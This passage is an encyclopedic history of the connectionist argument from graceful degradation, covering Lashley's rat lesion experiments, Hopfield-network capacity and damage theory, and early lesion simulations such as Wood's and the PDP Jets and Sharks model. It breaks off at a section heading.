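# Graceful degradation as evidence that neural networks resemble minds: a history of the argument

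## What the argument claims and where it came from

Graceful degradation is a gradual fall in performance as a system suffers damage, receives noisy input or meets unfamiliar conditions. Engineers use the term for machines that keep working, though less well, after a part fails. In cognitive science, connectionists hold that networks of simple units explain cognition best, and that a network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections. Artificial networks of this kind often lose ability gradually as experimenters remove parts of them, and brains often do the same after injury. Since the 1970s, connectionists have cited this similarity as evidence that minds work like these networks.

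In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Brains degrade gracefully. Injury usually weakens abilities by degrees, and seldom deletes one memory while leaving every other intact.
2. Artificial networks that spread each item over many units also degrade gracefully.
3. Conventional symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to structured symbols, do not. A small fault can stop them altogether.
4. Minds are therefore probably more like such networks than like conventional symbolic programs.

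This is an argument from a shared trait, so its conclusion is only probable, and it is weaker the more easily a rival kind of system can acquire the trait. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh give the usual support for step 3, which is that a computer keeps an item at one address and loses it if a single bit of the address flips, whereas a brain tolerates the loss of neurons and recalls a whole memory from part of it. Thomas and McClelland's *Connectionist models of cognition* lists graceful degradation among the properties that connectionist systems share with human cognition. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002) discusses it under the heading "The Allure of the Connectionist Approach", along with neural plausibility and the capacity to learn.

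### Four items stored two ways

A unit is a simple processing element, loosely modelled on a nerve cell, with a level of activation that usually lies between 0 and 1. A connection links two units, and its weight is the number that gives its strength. Each unit adds up the activations that reach it, multiplying each by the weight of the connection it came along:

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activation of a sending unit j and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to the receiving unit i. Another rule, often a smoothed threshold, turns this net input into the unit's new activation. Learning consists of changing the weights.

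Suppose four units have to represent four items. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in several items. The table shows both, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

| Item | Local | Distributed | Distributed, unit 1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1000 | 1100 | –100 |
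| dog | 0100 | 0011 | –011 |
| cup | 0010 | 1010 | –010 |
| key | 0001 | 0101 | –101 |

If unit 1 fails in the local scheme, "cat" is lost and the other three items are unaffected. In the distributed scheme, all four items can still be told apart, because the three remaining units give each a different pattern. But "cat" and "key", which used to differ in two units, now differ in only one, so another fault could more easily make them indistinguishable.

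The items stored in a network usually share connections as well as units. In superposition, a network stores many items in the same set of weights, so losing one connection weakens many memories slightly. Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö (1981) explain in *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems* that the first models of this type aimed only to show that memories superimposed in the same elements could still be recalled separately.

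### Three tolerances and two kinds of damage

The term "graceful degradation" covers three abilities that much of the literature does not distinguish. Damage tolerance means that performance declines gradually when units or connections are lost. Noise tolerance means that it declines gradually when the input is incomplete or corrupt. Task tolerance means that the system gives a reasonable partial response to a task that is unfamiliar or only partly understood. Thomas and McClelland, for instance, group the first two together when they write of degradation "under damage or noise".

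A system can have one of these without another. The distributed code above survives the loss of any single unit, provided that the comparison leaves out the lost unit, but it handles noise badly. If unit 2 fails to fire while the network is reading "cat", the pattern becomes 1000, which is exactly as close to "cup" as to "cat". The two problems also need different remedies. In the doctoral thesis *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, Willshaw (1971) pointed out that a computer store could handle slightly wrong addresses by keeping pointers at them, and could handle damage by keeping the same information in several places.

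Task tolerance is further removed from graceful degradation, since it requires neither damage nor degraded input. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, the American neuropsychologist Karl Lashley (1930) mentioned animals that had learned a habit while some of their limbs were paralysed. They could later carry it out with those limbs immediately, although they had never practised the movements.

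The effect of damage also depends on how the lost parts are selected. They may be lost at random or, in the worst case, be the parts whose loss does the most harm. In the distributed code, four of the six possible pairs of units can be removed and all the items will stay distinct. Losing units 1 and 4 makes "cat" identical to "key" and "dog" identical to "cup", and losing units 2 and 3 also merges the items two by two. Removing two units at random therefore leaves the memory intact two times in three, while an adversary who knows the code can always pick a pair whose loss leaves only half as many distinct patterns. Brain injuries fit neither description well, because a stroke or a surgeon's cut destroys neighbouring tissue in a shape that follows anatomy.

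### Lashley's rats

Step 1 draws heavily on Lashley's experiments on rats in the 1920s and 1930s. Researchers had long disputed whether memories are stored in particular places in the brain. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, Shepherd Ivory Franz found in 1902 that cats with lesions of the frontal cortex forgot how to escape from a puzzle box, but that some of them quickly relearned it. Franz inferred that one part of the brain could substitute for another, and later taught Lashley the surgery. Lashley published *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* in 1929.

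The largest set of data came four years later, in Lashley and Wiley's *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*. They destroyed between 1 and 65 per cent of the cortex in 127 rats and compared them with 60 normal ones. Each rat learned a wooden maze with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, and nearly all then learned a second maze with 8. Electrical contacts in the floor recorded errors. The rats ran five trials a day for food until they had made ten faultless runs in a row or reached the limit of 150 trials in the first maze and 100 in the second. Lashley and Wiley then reconstructed each lesion from thin slices of the brain, without looking at the animal's training record.

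In the second maze normal rats made 33 errors on average. Rats that had lost less than 10 per cent of the cortex made 53, and the averages for each further tenth were 143, 293, 449 and 964. The best-fitting curve was

E = 38.39 e^(0.0698L)

where E is the number of errors and L the percentage of cortex destroyed. On this curve errors double with roughly every ten percentage points of cortex lost. Earlier and smaller studies had hinted at a threshold near 15 or 20 per cent; Lashley and Wiley found none. The decline was gradual in the sense that it had no cliff, but it steepened as the lesions grew.

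Lashley summed up such results in two terms. Mass action means that the efficiency of a complex function falls with the amount of tissue lost. Equipotentiality means that any intact part of a functional area can do what the destroyed parts did. In 1930 Lashley stated both in strong form for the maze, claiming that equal amounts of destruction produced equal loss anywhere in the cortex. The data of 1933 supported mass action better than equipotentiality. Among rats with lesions of about 16 per cent, confined largely to a single area, average errors were 154 for the motor area, 173 for the area serving touch and 157 for the visual area, but only 92 for the auditory area. Each group had 11 to 14 rats, and Lashley and Wiley called the evidence on exact equivalence inconclusive. Fourteen rats with sizeable lesions also did far better than others with equal damage, and the experimenters could not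 find out why.

These figures concern learning after an injury. The connectionist argument relies more on the loss of what an animal already knew, which was less closely related to lesion size. In Lashley's earlier work with an eight-alley maze, the correlation between lesion size and poor performance was 0.86 for new learning and 0.51 for retention. For a maze with one blind alley, retention did not correlate with lesion size.

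Lesions did not affect other abilities the way they affected maze running. Lashley and Wiley gathered 22 such correlations from previous studies. Thirteen were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and only three lay between, which suggested two kinds of function rather than a continuum. A correlation near zero could arise because lesions made no difference, as in the simplest maze, or because performance depended in an all-or-nothing way on one critical area, as Lashley had found for pattern vision.

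Brightness discrimination fell between the two types. Lashley (1926) described the task in detail in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*. A rat had to enter a lit compartment and avoid a dark one until it had made thirty consecutive correct choices. Injury to the visual area abolished the habit, while injury elsewhere in the cortex did not affect it. Within the visual area, however, rats with larger lesions needed more retraining. The habit was local within the cortex as a whole but distributed within the visual area, so whether it counts as local or distributed depends on the scale.

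Critics questioned Lashley's method as well as his conclusions. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the experiments in 1931, and *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* (Gruevska, 2022) reconstructs the exchange that followed. Buytendijk objected that the heat of the cautery could kill cells beyond the visible wound, and that averages hid the odd ways individual rats moved, ate and reacted to sounds. Damage beyond the wound bears directly on equipotentiality, because lesions that spread across boundaries make different areas look more alike than they are. Generalising from rats was another weakness. *The Influence of "Background Theories"* (Liggieri, 2026) quotes a 1933 letter in which Lashley, after a warning from the primatologist Robert Yerkes, admitted that he often caught himself making claims that went beyond the species studied.

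The gradual decline can also be explained without distributed memory. A rat in a maze uses touch, smell, hearing and sight. If each cue has its own local connection somewhere in the cortex, a bigger lesion will destroy more of these connections. Or the brain may keep several copies of each memory. Lashley partly answered the explanation by cues. Blinding a trained rat did not disturb the maze habit, whereas destroying the visual area abolished it, even in rats that had been blind throughout training. These results do not address the possibility of copies, and Lashley conceded in 1930 that the cells for a habit might be specialised but "widely and uniformly scattered".

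Lashley concluded that memory was a property of the total mass of tissue and did not depend on particular connections. He expected "very little disturbance of behavior" if a surgeon could slice off the cortex, turn it back to front and let the severed fibres join at random. Thomas and McClelland note that his findings held back early attempts to explain the mind by networks of neurons. Connectionists later cited in their own favour an observation that had first served as evidence against them. By then, researchers had built networks in which specific connections mattered and decline was still gradual.

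### From holograms to language models

The new idea came partly from optics. A hologram records, on a photographic plate, the interference between light from an object and a reference beam. Light from each point of the object reaches the whole plate, so every region carries information about the entire scene. A fragment of the plate can therefore still produce the entire image, though less sharply. In the 1960s several researchers proposed that the brain stores memories in a similar way.

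Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, a group at Edinburgh, questioned whether anything as elaborate as a hologram was necessary. Their paper *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969) argued that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive as a model. An associative memory returns a stored item when it receives another item that was paired with it. Willshaw's thesis defined a local store as one in which each location contributes to a single message, and a distributed store as one in which a location may serve several. His networks were explicitly designed to survive damage and use space efficiently, but they could work with damaged parts or inaccurate cues only by giving up some of their capacity. A computer store that keeps copies to protect against damage also gives up capacity.

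Later work put the argument in mathematical terms and brought it a wider audience. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network whose memories are attractors, stable states that the network settles into from nearby ones. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP), which made graceful degradation part of a general case for connectionism. A widely read demonstration of backpropagation appeared the same year. Backpropagation trains networks with intermediate layers of units by passing information about errors backwards through the connections. Bechtel and Abrahamsen recall that the contest between symbolic and connectionist modelling was at its height around 1991. Today's language models, which learn to predict text, also store their knowledge in weights, but they have billions of weights, while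 the networks of the 1980s had hundreds or thousands.

### Three inferences that can fail separately

A connectionist has to make three inferences to get from the likeness in steps 1 and 2 to the conclusion in step 4. One is that a system whose performance declines gradually must store its knowledge in distributed form. Scattered copies of local memories would produce a similar decline, so this inference requires another fact, such as a space limit that rules out copying or a pattern of errors that copies would not produce.

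Another step in the argument is the inference from distribution to brain-likeness. A hologram is also distributed and survives breakage, but that does not show that the brain works with coherent light. Two systems may both decline gradually but differ in the shape of the decline, the parts that matter most and the mistakes they make. A convincing comparison has to show that the network and the brain share some of those details.

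The last step leads from brain-likeness to a theory of cognition. Thomas and McClelland report the objection that resembling a brain does not make a model a more plausible account of thinking, since different hardware can carry out the same mental process. On that view, damage tolerance may belong to the implementation level, the machinery underneath, and classical theorists made this their main reply. Herbert Simon, a founder of the symbolic approach, had already written in 1976 that nothing in information-processing theories of memory was incompatible with distributed storage, in a passage that Kohonen and colleagues quote. Connectionists answer that thought has to happen in real time and that a given kind of hardware makes some computations much easier than others, so a theory of cognition should prefer the computations that brains perform easily. Even so, Thomas and McClelland hold that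 connectionism must be justified by providing better theories of cognition, not by its resemblance to the brain.

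## Mathematical theory: how associative memories respond to damage

In the 1970s and 1980s, theorists worked out why random losses can do little harm to networks that store their memories in particular connections, and how much such a network can lose before it fails altogether.

### Adding memories together

Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, described one of the simplest of these networks. It has two groups of N units, and each unit in the second group receives connections from M units in the first. To associate a pattern f in the first group with a pattern g in the second, the network changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends:

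Δwᵢⱼ ∝ gᵢfⱼ

The changes for all K associations add up in the same weights. When f appears again, the second group produces g plus noise from the other associations. For recognising a stored pattern, Anderson put the ratio of signal power to noise power at MN/K. The ratio rises with more units and more connections per unit, and falls with every memory added. Anderson found it suggestive that raccoons, which use their forepaws constantly, devote far more cortex to them than dogs do. Random loss of connections lowers M and therefore lowers the ratio in proportion, and no single connection matters more than any other.

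A linear network of this kind does not correct errors in its output. If the cue is made of 60 per cent of one stored pattern and 40 per cent of another, the network returns a blend of the two answers in the same proportions, which is usually meaningless. Hopfield (1982) used this example in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* to introduce a network that returns only one answer.

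### Hopfield's network step by step

Hopfield's network has a single group of N units, each connected to all the others. A unit is either on (1) or off (0), and a memory is a pattern of N ones and zeros. To store n memories, the network sets its weights by the rule

wᵢⱼ = Σₛ (2aᵢˢ − 1)(2aⱼˢ − 1), with wᵢᵢ = 0

where aᵢˢ is the state of unit i in memory s. Each memory adds 1 to the weight between two units that are in the same state and subtracts 1 if they are in different states. The weight from i to j is therefore the same as the weight from j to i.

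Recall begins when a cue sets the units to a starting pattern. The units then update one at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up its weighted input from the units that are on, and turns on if the total is positive or off if it is negative.

Suppose a network's only memory is 1100, the pattern for "cat" in the previous section's distributed code. Units 1 and 2 have a weight of +1 between them, as do units 3 and 4, and the other four weights are −1. If the network starts at 1000, which is "cat" with one bit missing, unit 2 receives +1 and turns on. Units 3 and 4 receive negative input and stay off, so the network settles at 1100. The rule also makes the mirror image, 0011, stable, even though it was not stored.

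Hopfield proved that the updating has to stop. The proof uses a quantity that physicists call energy:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ

When unit i changes by Δaᵢ, the energy E changes by −Δaᵢ times the unit's input. A unit turns on only if its input is positive and off only if it is negative, so every change lowers E. Because the network has a finite number of patterns, E cannot keep falling forever, and the network must settle into an attractor. If the storage rule has worked, the attractors include the memories, and a network started from a cue that resembles a memory settles into that memory.

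Dehghani (2026) notes in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that the proof requires symmetric weights and units that update one at a time. If all the units update at once, the network can alternate forever between two patterns. The proof also guarantees only that the network will settle, possibly in a pattern that mixes several memories or matches none.

### What Hopfield measured

Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units with random patterns as memories. When a 100-unit network held 5 memories and started exactly at one of them, it almost always stayed there. When the network held 15, about half the runs ended with fewer than five wrong bits, and the others ended in a quite different state. Hopfield concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N memories before errors become severe.

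Other simulations tested noise tolerance in a network of 30 units storing 5 memories. If the cue had up to 5 wrong bits, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90 per cent of the time. The success rate then fell smoothly to 20 per cent at 12 wrong bits, about twice the rate expected by chance. When the network started from random patterns, about 85 per cent of runs ended in a memory or its mirror image, and 10 per cent ended in stable patterns with no obvious meaning.

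Hopfield also tried keeping only the sign of each weight. A network of 100 units with 9 memories then made about as many errors as an unaltered one with 12. In theory, a network with sign-only weights can store 2/π, or about 64 per cent, as many memories at the same error rate. Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, derived the same factor for newer versions of the network, in which more than two units interact at a time.

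Hopfield's 1982 paper gave damage much less attention. Its abstract claims that the network's collective properties are only weakly sensitive to "the failure of individual devices", but no simulation removed units or deleted a growing share of the connections. The closest simulations tested symmetry. Because real synapses work in one direction, Hopfield kept only one of the two connections between each pair of units. With half the connections missing, the network made more errors but still had stable patterns. Hopfield calculated that the signal-to-noise ratio should fall by a factor of √2, and the simulations were consistent with that. He applied the same calculation to any number of failed synapses and concluded that the network fails in a "soft" fashion. He therefore deduced the claim about damage, and the simulations supported it only for the loss of half the connections.

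### Why random losses do little harm

The deduction is short. Suppose that the network is in one of its memories, with about N/2 units on. Through the part of the weights that belongs to this memory, each active unit pushes a given unit by 1 towards its correct state, so the signal is N/2. Through the parts that belong to the other n − 1 memories, each active unit also contributes n − 1 pushes in random directions. These largely cancel, and leave noise with a typical size of √((n − 1)N/2). Dividing signal by noise gives

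R = √(N / (2(n − 1)))

A bit goes wrong when the noise outweighs the signal. The chance of this is the area of a bell curve's tail beyond R standard deviations, where R is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 units and 10 memories, R is about 2.36, and Hopfield gave the chance of error as 0.0091 per bit.

If a fraction d of the connections disappears at random, the signal shrinks by the factor 1 − d. The noise shrinks only by √(1 − d), because it is a sum of random contributions. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls from R to R√(1 − d). The next table applies this formula to 100 units and shows the expected number of wrong bits per 100 after each unit has updated once from a perfect start. The figures are a new calculation, not Hopfield's.

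| Connections lost | 5 memories | 10 memories |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 3.9 | 12 |
| 90% | 13 | 23 |

Losing half the connections raises the chance of error per bit from about 0.009 to 0.048 with 10 memories, and from about 0.0002 to 0.006 with 5. Even with half its connections gone, the network with 5 memories makes fewer errors than the intact network with 10. This is because R depends on N(1 − d)/(n − 1), so losing half the connections has the same effect as doubling the number of competing memories. A network with 5 memories and half its connections performs like an intact one with 9, and much of what looks like a special resistance to damage is spare capacity.

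How graceful the decline looks also depends on whether one counts correct bits or perfectly recalled memories. Hopfield estimated that with 10 memories, a given memory had about a 40 per cent chance of being stable in all 100 bits, compared with 60 per cent in the simulations. By the same estimate, the chance drops to less than 1 per cent when half the connections are lost, which would look like a collapse to an experimenter who scored only perfect recall, even though 95 bits in 100 are still right.

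### Copies as an alternative

Spare capacity protects other kinds of memory as well. A network of 100 units has 4,950 weights, one for each pair, and 5 memories contain 500 bits. A plain table with 4,950 cells could keep nine copies of every bit. Suppose half its cells fail at random and the failed cells can be identified. All nine copies of a bit are lost in one case out of 512, and a guess is then wrong half the time, so about one bit in a thousand comes out wrong. The damaged network's error rate is six in a thousand. A better choice of thresholds, which Hopfield said would double the number of memories at a given accuracy, would reduce the network's rate to about 0.2 in a thousand. Copying and superposition therefore give similar protection for a similar amount of hardware.

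Unlike the table, the network can recall a memory from part of it, without an address. But noise in the cue and damage to the connections both reduce the number of memories that the network can handle. In Bhattacharjee and Martin's analysis, a cue with a fraction δ of its bits wrong multiplies this number by (1 − 2δ)², and the loss of a fraction d of the connections multiplies it by 1 − d. If 10 per cent of the bits in the cue are wrong and half the connections are missing, 32 per cent of the original capacity remains. The closer the network is to full, the less noise and damage it can tolerate.

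### The capacity limit

Recall stops degrading gracefully once the network stores too many memories. Hopfield warned that exceeding capacity "makes all memory states irretrievable" unless the network has some way of forgetting old ones. In the most extreme test, with 500 memories in 100 units, none of the memories was stable. Even then, an observer could usually tell old patterns from new ones, because the units changed state faster at first when the starting pattern was unfamiliar.

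The physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, then calculated the limit for very large networks. They used methods from the study of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. Their units had the values +1 and −1, which has the same effect as Hopfield's better thresholds. As long as the network holds fewer than 0.138N memories, it has a stable pattern very close to each one. About 1.5 per cent of the bits in that pattern are wrong just below the limit, and the pattern no longer exists just above it. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, described the loss as "catastrophic", with the average error jumping to 50 per cent, no better than chance.

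The simple signal-to-noise formula does not predict this jump. With +1 and −1 units, it gives an error rate that rises smoothly through the limit, where it is only about 0.4 per cent. Dehghani explains that the formula treats the noise as fixed, whereas in a running network each wrong bit alters the input to all the other units and adds to the noise. Below the limit the network settles with a few errors, but above it the errors cause more errors until no trace of the memory remains.

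The value 0.138 agrees well with Hopfield's 0.15, although the two come from slightly different networks and criteria. Dehghani stresses that the limit of 0.138N holds for one storage rule and for random, unrelated patterns, and that other rules can approach N memories under suitable criteria. The 0.138N limit also allows small errors. Amit and colleagues confirm that if every bit of every memory must be stable, the limit is much lower, at N/(2 ln N). For 100,000 units, that is about 4,300 memories instead of 13,800.

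### When damage becomes overload

A network that loses units can reach the limit without learning anything new. Removing units from a Hopfield network leaves a smaller one with the same number of memories, and its limit is 0.138 times the number of surviving units. The following figures are again calculated from the published theory, not taken from any of these papers. A large network with 5 memories for every 100 units reaches the limit after losing 64 per cent of its units. With 10 memories for every 100 units, it reaches the limit after losing 28 per cent, and with 12, after losing 13 per cent. Up to that point, at most about 1.5 per cent of the surviving bits are wrong in any of these networks.

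The theory of large Hopfield networks predicts that, rather than declining gradually, performance stays almost unchanged over a wide range of damage and then collapses suddenly. Dehghani's simulations show that the decline is gentler in small networks, because having few units blurs the transition. Lashley and Wiley's rats showed no sudden collapse, so a connectionist who cites Hopfield's network to explain that kind of data has to explain why.

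Random loss of connections is harder to analyse than loss of units. Sompolinsky extended the theory to cover it in *Neural networks with nonlinear synapses and a static noise* (1986), treating decayed synapses as a fixed source of noise. Mimura, Kimoto and Okada similarly show, in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth*, that keeping a random fraction c of the connections has the same effect as multiplying every weight by random noise with a variance of (1 − c)/c. The variance is 1 when half the connections remain and 9 when a tenth remain. Their predictions agreed well with simulations of 3,000 units that kept 100, 30 or 10 per cent of their connections.

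Mimura and colleagues also report Sompolinsky's finding that a thinned network stores more per remaining connection than a full one. *Reducing a cortical network to a Potts model yields storage capacity estimates* (2017) gives about 0.14 memories per connection to each unit in a full network and about 0.4 in a very sparse one, provided that connections disappear in pairs and the weights stay symmetric. Capacity therefore falls more slowly than the number of connections. Bhattacharjee and Martin found that it falls in exact proportion, but their result covers only a single round of updating, before errors can feed back.

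When each connection can fail independently of its partner, damage can make the connections asymmetric, which was Hopfield's chief worry. The energy function then no longer guarantees that the network will come to rest. According to Sompolinsky's review, large networks with random asymmetry always wander chaotically, even without noise. But if the asymmetry is weak enough, they wander only within a small region around each memory, and an observer can still identify the memory by averaging over time.

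Derrida, Gardner and Zippelius (1987), in *An Exactly Solvable Asymmetric Neural Network Model*, solved an extreme case in which each unit receives very few connections relative to the size of the network. This network can store up to 2/π, or about 0.64, memories per connection. As the load approaches that limit, the match between the network's state and the memory shrinks continuously to zero. Sompolinsky attributes the sudden failure of Hopfield's network to its strong nonlinearity and abundant feedback. Both networks store every memory across many connections, but only Hopfield's fails suddenly, so whether a network degrades gradually depends at least as much on its wiring as on distributed storage.

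### A theorem about graceful degradation

In *The Devil and the Network* (1990), the electrical engineers Biswas and Venkatesh described the common belief that damage to components has little effect on what neural networks compute as a "folk theorem". They noted that it is false in general, because a network with a local representation, made of "grandmother cells", loses an item when its cell dies. They proved a precise version for a Hopfield-style network in which a "devil" cuts connections at random.

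Suppose that each connection survives with probability p, and require the network to correct, in one simultaneous update, a cue in which a fraction ρ of the n bits are wrong. (Here n is the number of units.) The capacity is then

(1 − 2ρ)² pn / (2 ln(pn²))

With 10,000 units and 10 per cent of the cue wrong, this comes to about 174 memories for the intact network and 90 after it loses half its connections. Biswas and Venkatesh describe this as graceful degradation. The network fails catastrophically only when p falls below roughly (ln n)/n, which leaves each unit with on the order of ln n connections. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.

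Capacity in this theorem is the number of memories that a network with the surviving connections could hold, which is different from how many existing memories survive the damage. By Biswas and Venkatesh's definition, once a large network contains more memories than its capacity, the chance that it can correct cues for all of them approaches zero. A network that held 170 memories before the damage would be far over its new capacity of 90, and would almost certainly fail to correct cues for at least some of them. A network that held 50 would still correct cues for all of them, so the theorem agrees with the simpler calculation that damage is harmless as long as the network has spare capacity.

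### What this can show about brains

Hopfield's network stores every memory in specific weights, and shuffling those weights would destroy all the memories, yet the network tolerates the random loss of many connections. A system can therefore degrade gradually even when its particular connections matter. So Lashley could not validly infer from gradual loss that particular connections were unimportant, whether or not any brain resembles Hopfield's network.

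Showing that brains work this way would require showing that they satisfy the assumptions, and several look doubtful. Sompolinsky listed some in the 1988 review. The theory of Hopfield's network needs random memories in which about half the units are active, whereas activity in the cortex is far lower. The network also has symmetric connections, which are rare in brains. Each of its units sends out both excitatory and inhibitory connections, while a cortical neuron generally sends only one kind. Some of these differences can be fixed. Willshaw's earlier network, for example, works with sparse activity and two-valued synapses, and stores far more than Hopfield's when few units are active. But Sompolinsky judged that the effect of such models on neuroscience had so far been "marginal", and it was not clear whether a unit should stand for a neuron or for something smaller or larger. Dehghani,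 writing almost four decades later, calls Hopfield's model a theorem about an effective circuit, not a reconstruction of the cortex.

The assumption of random damage is just as restrictive. In the formulas of Mimura and colleagues, the effect of damage depends on how closely the surviving weights match the original ones, which varies greatly with which connections are lost. For a network with many memories, whose weights follow a bell curve, their expression for the signal-to-noise ratio implies that deleting half the connections at random leaves 50 per cent of the squared ratio. Deleting the weakest half leaves 93 per cent, and deleting the strongest half leaves 7 per cent. A disease that attacked heavily used synapses would therefore have very different effects from one that destroyed the same number of synapses at random. These models also have no regions, so they do not represent a stroke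 that removes a whole region.

A closer comparison would need more detail than gradual decline, and the theory supplies some. It predicts that tolerance to damage should shrink as a network stores more memories, and that damage should produce particular mistakes. Derrida and colleagues analysed how their sparse network handles two memories that resemble each other. If the two agree in 60 per cent of their bits, their formulas imply that the network can distinguish them up to a load of about 0.41 memories per connection. Between that load and about 0.92, it still responds to both, but with the same blurred pattern for each. Memories that resemble no other are lost at 0.64. As connections disappear, the load on the remaining ones rises, so such a network would first confuse similar items, then lose the distinctive ones, and finally lose what the similar items have in common.

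## Computer experiments: damaging small networks, 1977 to 1988

Hopfield deduced that a network would tolerate damage but barely tested the claim. Other researchers built small networks, damaged them and counted the errors. Charles Wood did this in 1978, four years before Hopfield's paper. In 1986 the PDP volumes turned such findings into a general claim about minds. With one exception, the networks had fewer than a hundred units.

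### Eight inputs and eight outputs

Wood lesioned a model that Anderson, Silverstein and colleagues had published the year before in *Distinctive Features, Categorical Perception, and Probability Learning* (1977). The model extended Anderson's 1972 associative memory by letting a group of units feed back onto itself and by capping each unit's activity. Anderson and colleagues wanted the units to behave differently from one another rather than duplicate one another, and wrote, "Simple redundancy is the most uninteresting way to provide reliability."

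They illustrated the storage rule with eight input units, eight output units and four associations. Each input pattern consists of eight values of equal size, some positive and some negative. Any two input patterns match in exactly four places, which prevents them from interfering. The output patterns are arbitrary, and the third and fourth are nearly the same. The contributions of all four associations add up in the same 64 weights, yet each input produces exactly the right output.

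In *Variations on a Theme by Lashley*, Wood reported that performance tended to fall as the simulated lesions grew, as in Lashley's mass action. He also reported that losing certain single units had large effects, sometimes selective enough to look like the loss of a specialised part. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, attributes these single-unit effects mainly to the tiny size of the model, in which single neurons acted as "modules".

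Anderson and colleagues' worked example is small enough to show how both results can arise. The figures below are new calculations from its published patterns, not Wood's measurements. Whichever single input unit fails, every answer keeps seven eighths of its strength, and an eighth of each of the other three answers is added to it or subtracted from it. If s input units fail, every answer keeps 1 − s/8 of its strength. In this respect, both of Lashley's principles hold exactly for the input units.

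The output units do not. The table gives the percentage of each answer's power that is lost when a single output unit is removed. Power is the sum of the squares of the answer's eight values.

| Output unit lost | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 20 | 8 | 45 | 80 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Losing unit 2 damages answer 2 but not answer 1, while losing unit 3 damages answer 1 but not answer 2. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and have often taken it as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Here it arises because only the second output pattern has a nonzero value at unit 2. The eight weights leading to that unit therefore hold information about only one association, although the network as a whole stores its associations in superposition.

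Larger lesions of the input units also vary in their effects. Of the 70 ways to remove four of the eight units, two leave every answer exactly right but at half strength, six make two of the items indistinguishable, and the other 62 distort some of the answers. Because every case removes the same number of units, the same proportion of the correct answer survives, but the amount of the wrong answers mixed in with it depends on which units are removed.

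Paul Dean questioned Wood's interpretation in a comment published in 1980, and Wood defended it in a reply. They debated what an experimenter may conclude from a lesion, real or simulated. In the eight-unit example, an experimenter who removed output unit 2 could correctly conclude that it plays a special part in association 2, but not that the association is stored only there, because the other seven output units still produce 69 per cent of the answer's power. A lesion can therefore reveal a real specialisation within a network that has no separate mechanisms, and the experimenter cannot tell from the size of the effect which of the two conclusions is justified.

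In their *Reply to Grossberg*, Anderson and Silverstein (1978) described the model's approximations as over-simplifications that let them discuss a few aspects of the nervous system.

### Jets and Sharks

*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the first chapter of the PDP volumes, has a passage headed "Graceful degradation" about a network that stores nothing in distributed form. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton used this network to introduce memory that can be searched by content. The network holds facts about 27 members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has his own instance unit, with two-way excitatory connections to units for his name, gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation. Units for mutually exclusive properties, such as "single" and "married", inhibit one another, and so do the instance units.

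Activating "Shark" and "in his 20s" excites the instance unit for Ken, the only man who fits both, and Ken's unit then activates his name and other properties. The cue can also contain a mistake. Art is a single Jet in his forties, a pusher who left school after junior high. If a cue wrongly lists him as a Shark but is otherwise correct, it matches Art on four of five points and nobody else on more than three, so Art's unit receives the most support. McClelland and colleagues wrote that errors in the cue "will not be fatal unless they make the probe point to the wrong memory".

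When a cue contains less information, one mistake can make it match several people equally well. Ken is a single Shark in his twenties and a burglar. If a cue covers these four points but wrongly says he is married, it matches Ken on three of them, and it also matches Don, Earl, John and Lance on three.

All of this is noise tolerance, which comes from comparing the cue with every stored item at once. A conventional program that scored 27 records for similarity to the cue would tolerate the same mistakes. The network tolerates damage much less well than noise. If Ken's instance unit fails, nothing connects his name to his properties, though the other 26 men are unaffected.

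Losing a single connection does less harm. McClelland and colleagues simulated the network without the information that Lance is a burglar. Lance's remaining properties partly activated the units for men who resembled him. Those men were all burglars, so the network filled in his occupation correctly. McClelland and colleagues pointed out that such answers can be wrong. The network had inferred the occupation from similar men, so an experimenter who saw only the correct answer could mistake a guess for a surviving memory.

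McClelland and colleagues called the Jets and Sharks model a stepping stone to more distributed ones, and they described a distributed network later in the chapter. It has four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell, and it learns to associate the sight of a rose with its smell. They wrote that its performance "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage", including the removal of whole units or random sets of connections. They worked through a case with one input missing but reported no damage experiment. A simple calculation shows that if the network has learned both a rose and a steak and then loses one input unit, all four outputs keep the right sign, though two fall to half strength. If it loses the wrong two input units, it can no longer tell the rose from the steak.

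### Twenty words in twenty units

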